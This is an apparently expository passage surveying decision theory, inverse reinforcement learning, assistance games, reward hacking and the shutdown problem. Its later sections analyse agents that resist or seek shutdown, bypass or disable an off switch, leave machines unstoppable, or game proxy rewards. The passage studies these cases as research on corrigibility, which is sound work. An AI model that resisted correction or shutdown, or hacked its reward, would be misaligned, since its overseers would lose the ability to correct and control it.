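These agents choose well in some problems, but their method is not a general account of what would happen if a program gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always answers "Low" in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program never answers "Med", so it also proves "if the program answers 'Med', it gets 3". The method can therefore identify "Med" as the program's best answer. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a simple program would get by answering differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

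Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that genuine consequences have shorter proofs than spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which an agent that takes action 1 gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while an agent that takes any other action gets 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".

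PA then has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. If the agent takes action 1, PA has proved that it yields 10. PA can also prove that the agent takes it, so PA proves that the agent gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would yield 0. In fact PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would yield 10. But PA has no proof of this, so the agent gets 5.

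Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that manipulates an agent through bets on the outcomes of its actions. The trader bets heavily that a good action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids that action, so the bet is never settled, and the trader keeps its money and can repeat the bet. One attempted fix is to make the agent occasionally try actions at random.

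Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes a mathematical sentence, possibly a false one, and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. Since they cannot define one, they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on the output of its decision procedure. This graph is easy to draw for Newcomb's problem, but no general rule is known for drawing it from source code.

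*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a simpler solution, but a reader replied that it amounts to the do operator from causal theory and might fail in cases like the absent-minded driver problem.

The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues and the infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues both avoid having to define what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output.

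### Objections from philosophers

Some philosophers think FDT gives bad advice even when everyone agrees on the graph. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines the last person in the universe choosing between two open boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated this person, predicted "right", and so put the bomb in the left-hand box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

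FDT recommends the left-hand box because, if the person's procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have predicted this and put no bomb there. But the person can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that someone who knows exactly what each option leads to should take the better one.

In a reply below the critique, Demski argues that one should judge policies by the probabilities before the person saw the boxes. Going left then leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, while going right always costs 100 dollars. By this measure, going left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another reader points out that the answer depends on what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty box, a person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can go right under updateless theory.

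Demski's reply is a good argument for adopting the policy in advance, but it does not show that the person should take the bomb now. MacAskill distinguishes between which acts are right and what sort of agent to be. Under causal decision theory, it can be right to become someone who pays drivers and cooperates with copies, even though each such act is still a mistake.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer one dollar, once, if that would save you from ruin. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. FDT agents face blackmail less often, but among agents who already face it, those who follow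 causal decision theory do better.

Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them, and he ends up worse off than an agent who follows causal decision theory. A reader objected that the story needs an endless line of miserable ancestors if each generation's choice perfectly matches the last. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be imperfect, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents would do better.

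Other objections concern the missing definition. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. Schwarz notes that if FDT's suppositions work this way, supposing a false output implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square. If they work some other way, the resulting probabilities break the standard rules, so they may fall outside the theorem by James Joyce that Yudkowsky and Soares use to derive expected utility from conditions on preferences. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a", which is not mathematically impossible.

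MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. If the sign means "negative" to its users, the two calculators run different algorithms, and if it means "positive", they run the same one. FDT's advice would then depend on how one interprets the predictor's symbols. Demski replies that other theories have related problems, since evidential theory also breaks down for programs that can prove what they will do.

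A predictor might also rely on something like nationality and never model the agent's reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that an FDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks the theory loses much of its appeal as a result, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

### Why philosophers have taken it further

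The problem has better standing in philosophy than in mathematics. Levinstein and Soares's paper appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and even critics engage with the theory in detail. But the journal that consulted Schwarz rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, mainly because of its presentation, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, describes the debate as at an impasse. The theorems about modal UDT, by contrast, appeared as posts on a research forum. Forum members thought one lemma was unpublished folklore until a contributor found it in a book by the logician George Boolos.

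A likely reason is that philosophers can work without the missing definition. They can stipulate, case by case, what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and then argue about which choice is rational. Levinstein and Soares do this and leave the general theory for later. A mathematician would need that general theory, or at least a test that a proposed definition must pass. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that a satisfactory definition might not exist.

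## Inferring values and beliefs from behaviour

A decision theory describes how an agent should pursue its goals, but someone has to supply the goals, and short descriptions of them often go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. An alternative to describing the goals is to let the machine infer what people value from their behaviour.

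Economists studied how to infer preferences from behaviour before AI researchers did. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a rational shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined a similar problem for AI, called inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time.

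The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the reward function, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the policy. This is harder than interpreting a purchase, because people take some steps only for what they lead to.

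### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose someone can go from home to the office directly or through a park, and γ = 1/2. Two candidate reward functions are:

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 3 | 3 |
| Home to park | 2 | 7 |
| Park to office | 4 | −6 |

The direct route is worth 3 under both rewards. The route through the park is worth 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 under the first and 7 − ½ × 6 = 4 under the second. The park route is therefore better under both, although arriving at the office from the park is pleasant under the first reward and unpleasant under the second.

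The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Here the park has potential 10 and the other states 0. Entering the park adds 5 and leaving it subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 5. On every route, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so all routes from the same state have their total reward changed by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

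We can infer even less about the rewards from optimal behaviour. The person would still walk through the park if the reward for the direct route were −100, so watching them shows only that this reward is less than 4.

A person's mistakes can reveal how much more they value one option than another, whereas choices without mistakes reveal only which option they value more. In a common model of noisy choice, a person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more they value it and β measures their reliability. If β is 1, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more.

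*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much various kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper after peer review. In the table, a history is a sequence of states and actions.

| Data | What they leave undetermined |
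|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational actions in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution (explained below) |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
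| Noisy comparisons of all possible parts of histories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible parts of histories | The scale at least, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero, besides rewards for impossible steps |

This ambiguity often does no harm, because most of these sources are enough to find a best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

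A new environment is riskier because of redistribution, which changes the rewards for the states an action can lead to but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0 for reaching them have the same average as rewards of 1 and 3, so we cannot tell from someone's actions which pair is correct. If the first state's probability rises to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities for an action change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, as they do in this example.

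Observing people in several environments reduces the ambiguity. A learner can sometimes create that variety itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a learner can learn a partner's reward function efficiently if the learner's policies strongly affect the outcomes of the partner's actions.

### Goals and errors

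All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their values into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess might want to win and play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or not care about the result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the case where the learner must infer both people's values and the errors they make in acting on them.

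One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore includes all the person's biases. The learner knows the person's policy π completely, and a pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair that explains π, because the planner could ignore its input and always return π.

That planner looks contrived, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The proof that this does not help goes as follows:

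1. Given any pair that explains π, a short additional program recovers π by applying p to R. So no explanation can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Given π, short programs also produce three degenerate explanations. In one, the planner ignores rewards and all rewards are zero. In another, the planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses the signs, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.
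3. The degenerate explanations are therefore only slightly more complex than π, which puts them among the simplest explanations there are.
4. For any explanation (p, R), let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) also explains π, and it is about equally simple.

By the fourth step, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every state.

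The argument requires a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation and its opposite are both among the simplest.

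Inference therefore needs assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour alone. The simplest is that people are rational, or make random errors of a known kind. But human errors are often systematic. Suppose a learner assigns a 27% probability to someone choosing the worse option each time. Ten such choices in a row then have a probability of about two in a million, so the learner will infer that a habitual procrastinator prefers to put things off.

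Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, including short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with preferences. Another approach starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone, and a machine could use the same ones. This makes the theorem less discouraging, but researchers still need to state those assumptions precisely, and people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

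### A game with one shared reward

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone while a machine watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning might come to want coffee itself, when it should make coffee for them. The second is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

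"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about θ from what the human does.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

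Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 1/2 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1, the robot can take this as a sign that both matter and make 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's turn by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's turn by 4.1.

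For any θ, making one item of each kind leads to a total of 51, and making two paperclips leads to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ. At the best equilibrium, the human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that expected an efficient demonstration would misinterpret this choice, because an efficient worker makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent, which is exponentially easier than the general problem for two players with private information. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach gave better results than efficient ones.

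Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to assistance games, because the robot has to know how the human's actions depend on θ. Making two staples means one thing if the human is working efficiently, another if the human is teaching, and nothing if the human is choosing at random. The optimal solution also assumes that both players follow a strategy they agreed on beforehand, which the inventors of assistance games call clearly infeasible with real people. Still, uncertainty about θ changes the robot's incentives and can even give it a reason to let a person switch it off.

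Others have continued this work. Earlier experiments used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the method to about 10⁴⁰⁰. General solutions are still too slow to compute while a robot is acting, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of games in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who learn over many rounds. In the long run, its efficient algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. With these matching upper and lower bounds, the problem has become part of theoretical computer science.

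### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A reward function, whether written by people or learned by a machine, is a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward function. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another under one function but lower under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, improving a policy according to the proxy can never make it worse according to the true reward.

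Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. If the robot can randomise, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning only the attic half the time (worth 0.5 by both measures) above always cleaning only the kitchen (worth 0 by the proxy but 1 in truth).

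The paper's main theorem shows that this failure is general. If the robot can use any randomised policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The idea of the proof is geometric:

1. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so it is a linear function of the counts.
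2. By varying its action probabilities slightly, an agent can move the counts a little in any direction that the environment permits.
3. Each reward function has a direction in which value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small move goes forward along one and backward along the other, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.
4. So the directions must be the same, and then the two functions rank all policies alike.

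Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because this set also contains all small variations of some policy. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, where there are always safe proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward.

Some of the ambiguity in reward learning is harmless. A learned reward ranks every policy correctly if it differs from the true one only in scale, or by shaping with equal potential at all starting states. But a reward that is merely close to the true one is generally hackable.

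Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a cleaning robot's proxy as hackable if solving climate change would score badly on it, although a robot learning to wash dishes would not find that policy. Hackable proxies are also not always hacked in practice. In a separate study of hand-made proxies, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition. It requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts optimisation as hacking only if the true reward falls below what that policy achieves.

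### From behaviour to beliefs

If an observer knows an agent's goal, the agent's behaviour can reveal what it believes. Levine gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works.

For example, suppose there are two types of patient. Treatment A works only on type 1, at a rate r that the observer does not know, and treatment B works only on type 2, at a rate of 60%. The agent wants to cure as many patients as possible. The observer changes the share α of type 1 patients, tells the agent, and watches which treatment it chooses. A cures a share αr of the patients and B cures 0.6(1 − α). If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4r = 0.36, so the agent is acting as if r is 90%.

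Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem based on this method in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The agent makes one decision, which affects its score but not the environment. The observer can change any variable in the environment, for instance by fixing its value, and can mix such changes at random. The agent knows which change is in force. If it always chooses optimally, in almost all such problems its choices under these changes determine the complete causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its score. If it falls short of the optimum by at most a small δ, its choices determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ.

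A causal model is also sufficient for choosing well after any such change, so performing well under all the changes is equivalent to having the information in a causal model. This makes precise the idea from cybernetics that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Many people take a theorem published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970 to show this, but they proved something considerably weaker.

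The theorem assumes a very competent agent. A doctor who moves to an unfamiliar ward has to cope with some changes but not every possible one, and an agent that can handle only a few changes may need only part of the model. The theorem also shows only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, not that the agent represents it internally.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents whose actions change the environment. The result assumes that the agent sees the whole state and, for every goal with up to n steps, succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

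The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, the agent can succeed by getting a certain outcome at most k times in n attempts, or by getting it more than k times. Its first move shows which it considers more likely, and the value of k at which its choice switches reveals the probability it assigns to the outcome.

An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, on goals of 101 steps, must know a 50% probability to within 0.1. With goals of 10,001 steps, it must know the probability to within 0.01. For an event with a probability of 0.001 and goals of 101 steps, the error bound is about 0.006, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to know the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is more likely to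 work.

ICML also published this paper. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes its assumptions, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites such a result as a reason to train language models to simulate environments. Such results are attractive for safety because an observer could extract a capable agent's model of the world and check it for errors. But the observer must know the agent's goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns if both the goal and the beliefs are unknown.

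Both theorems also assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Levine asks how many experiments an observer would need in Richens and Everitt's setting if each one showed only one action, sampled from a policy that may randomise. The answer should depend on both δ and the desired accuracy. In the treatment example, an agent that may lose up to 3 percentage points in the cure rate can switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.42. The observer would then infer a value of r between 83% and 98%, and more samples would not narrow this range. Levine suggests starting with problems that have only two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

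### Whose values?

A system that serves many people has to combine their values, which is the subject of social choice theory. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. With at least three options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

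- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Adding up people's rewards avoids Arrow's theorem by using the strength of preferences as well as their order. But preferences between lotteries do not determine the scale of a person's rewards. Suppose Ann values a park at 1 and a library at 0, while Ben values the library at 0.8 and the park at 0. The sum favours the park. Doubling Ben's numbers changes none of his choices but makes the sum favour the library. A machine can infer a scale from noisy choices, but only relative to how reliably each person chooses. If it assumed everyone was equally reliable, it would conclude that the more consistent person cared more.

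People may also try to influence the result. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that any voting rule under which at least three options can win either has a dictator or sometimes rewards insincere votes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people choose among options and then maximises the sum of their rewards. To mislead the robot, a person has to take an option they like less, which weakens the incentive to do so. This deterrent is likely to be weak if the robot does much more than the people it learns from. In the paperclip game, the human gave up only 0.02 to change the value of the robot's output by 4.1, and someone who wanted to mislead a robot might gain influence by giving up just as little.

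## Agents that accept being switched off

A machine that infers the wrong values does less harm if people can still switch it off. But almost any goal gives the machine a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. As a small test case, they posed the shutdown problem. An agent has a shutdown button, and its makers have written a utility function U_N that may misstate their goals. They want a utility function U under which the agent:

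- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- has no incentive to prevent a press,
- has no incentive to cause a press,
- builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too,
- otherwise maximises U_N.

Designers could penalize an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because the agent would still gain by finding a form of deception that the penalty's definition missed. They compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

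### Making the agent indifferent

In this model, the agent acts, someone does or doesn't press the button, and the agent acts again. The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. The size of this fixed utility is critical. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if it continues, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so lowers its utility by 1 if it continues.

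| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent resists shutdown if the reward for it is too low and seeks shutdown if the reward is too high. A reward of 10 avoids both problems here, but only until the agent's prospects change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to such an event. The motivating scenario was a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Soares and colleagues studied a version that recalculates the payment for each first action a. If U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down properly, the agent gets U_S + f(a) after a press, where

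f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The agent then expects the same utility with or without a press, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Since f(a) doesn't depend on the final action, the agent still shuts down properly after a press. This meets the first condition and removes the incentives in the table.

But the expected value of a is now E[U_N | no press, a], so the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers U_N by 1 unit, and leaving them unstoppable would lower U_S by a million units after a press. The agent leaves them unstoppable because f(a) offsets the whole loss in U_S.

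A second failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

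Soares and colleagues compare this to the way an evidential agent manages the news, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. If the agent's utility were what it would have been after the same toss without a press, tails would be worth 0 even with the arm. They consider the problem of successors harder, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press has no reason to spend resources on stoppable successors.

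A later forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that a weak form of indifference conflicts with sensible betting between actions that make shutdown equally likely. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that provably meets six conditions like those above if its physical design is suitable and its environment isn't actively hostile to shutdown. Such an agent may still lobby people for other reasons.

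### Leaving the decision to a person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. They built on their assistance games, in which a robot serves a human without fully knowing her values. In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

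Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Turning itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so the robot keeps its off switch. The same argument proves that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility.

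The result depends on the human's choice carrying information and on how often she errs. If she pressed the switch at random with probability 1/2, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act. More generally, suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e), and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). When acting looks better than turning off, the robot waits only if e is below 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act.

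When the robot is 60% sure that its action is good (p = 0.6), it defers as long as the human errs no more than 40% of the time. If it becomes 95% sure and she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it bypasses the switch. The robot therefore defers less as it learns. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. However, the robot itself judges whether a person is too unreliable to defer to.

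More uncertainty helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot asks the human so often that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences to the robot. The paper finds that if she is not fully rational, the robot defers to her only if it is uncertain.

If the robot already knows everything the human knows, it learns nothing from her decision, and waiting can't be better than acting on its own judgement. Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that when the robot and the human each know something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because she also learns something from its proposal to act.

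A more serious problem is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. Suppose a programming error makes it consider only the values +5 and +10. It then regards any press of the off switch as a mistake, and it disables the switch if it thinks the human might press it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that agents that learn values can violate the conditions Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown button if their reward function is incorrect. Soares and colleagues had earlier described a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It tries to learn which, but resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch theorem thus needs realizability, meaning that the true reward function must be among those the robot considers, and an off switch matters most when the designers have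 made a mistake that violates this assumption.

### Why useful agents care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which features of an agent's preferences cause the difficulty, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent compares lotteries over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. It is indifferent between two lotteries if it considers each at least as good as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it considers neither at least as good as the other.

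The first of Thornley's three theorems concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it will do next and takes this into account now.
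- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions reliably tries to prevent or cause a press of the button, depending on which it prefers. The idea of the proof is that all three actions lead to equally good versions of the same two outcomes, so by Better Chances the agent prefers the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

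The agent could leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether it is pressed, but the second theorem shows that this is rare. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the last of which rules out preferential gaps. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown, and for a given shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. Each early outcome can then tie with at most one late outcome, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome can be ties, and the agent has a preference in the rest.

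The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to influence the button. Besides the second theorem's conditions, it assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and is indifferent between shutting down immediately after finding 50 facts and running for one more step without finding any. It then prefers finding no facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 to finding 50 and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to delay its shutdown. A more patient agent is more useful but would give up more.

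Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result of training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. The agent might become averse only to the methods of interference that training covered, and a patient agent would sometimes give up a great deal to find another. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain from interfering.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements instead. The agent must not prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, but it is no longer forbidden to cause them, because it might be better for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

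### Preferences with gaps

Thornley suggests looking for a condition that a useful agent could safely violate. Utility indifference, for example, violates Option Set Independence. Thornley has focused on violating Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. Someone indifferent between two jobs would choose whichever paid an extra dollar, but someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music usually still can't if one of them pays a dollar more.

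In Thornley's later proposal, the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It prefers five facts to four if it shuts down at the same time in both cases, but has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however many facts each brings. All 36 pairs in the example can then be gaps. Under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length.

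Suppose an agent would find 4 facts before an early shutdown and 10 before a late one, each with a probability of 50%. If it interferes with the button, it finds one fewer fact in either case, but the chance of an early shutdown falls to 10%. An ordinary maximiser interferes, because this raises its average from 7 facts to 8.4. Thornley's agent compares the results separately for each shutdown time, 4 facts with 3 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone. It still has a reason to work well, because it prefers more facts for any given length of run. By the same reasoning, however, it would not give up any facts to avoid an accident whose only effect was to end its run early.

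The standard objection to incomplete preferences is a money pump. Suppose the agent can have an early shutdown with five facts, and someone offers to swap this for a late shutdown. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then accept a second swap, for an early shutdown with four facts, which leaves it with one fact fewer and nothing in return. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, among others, uses arguments of this kind to defend Completeness.

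One reply is that the agent can accept each swap but doesn't have to. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up early shutdown with five facts, it would refuse early shutdown with four. This blocks the money pump but could bring back the original problem, because if the second swap is letting someone press the button, the rule makes the agent refuse.

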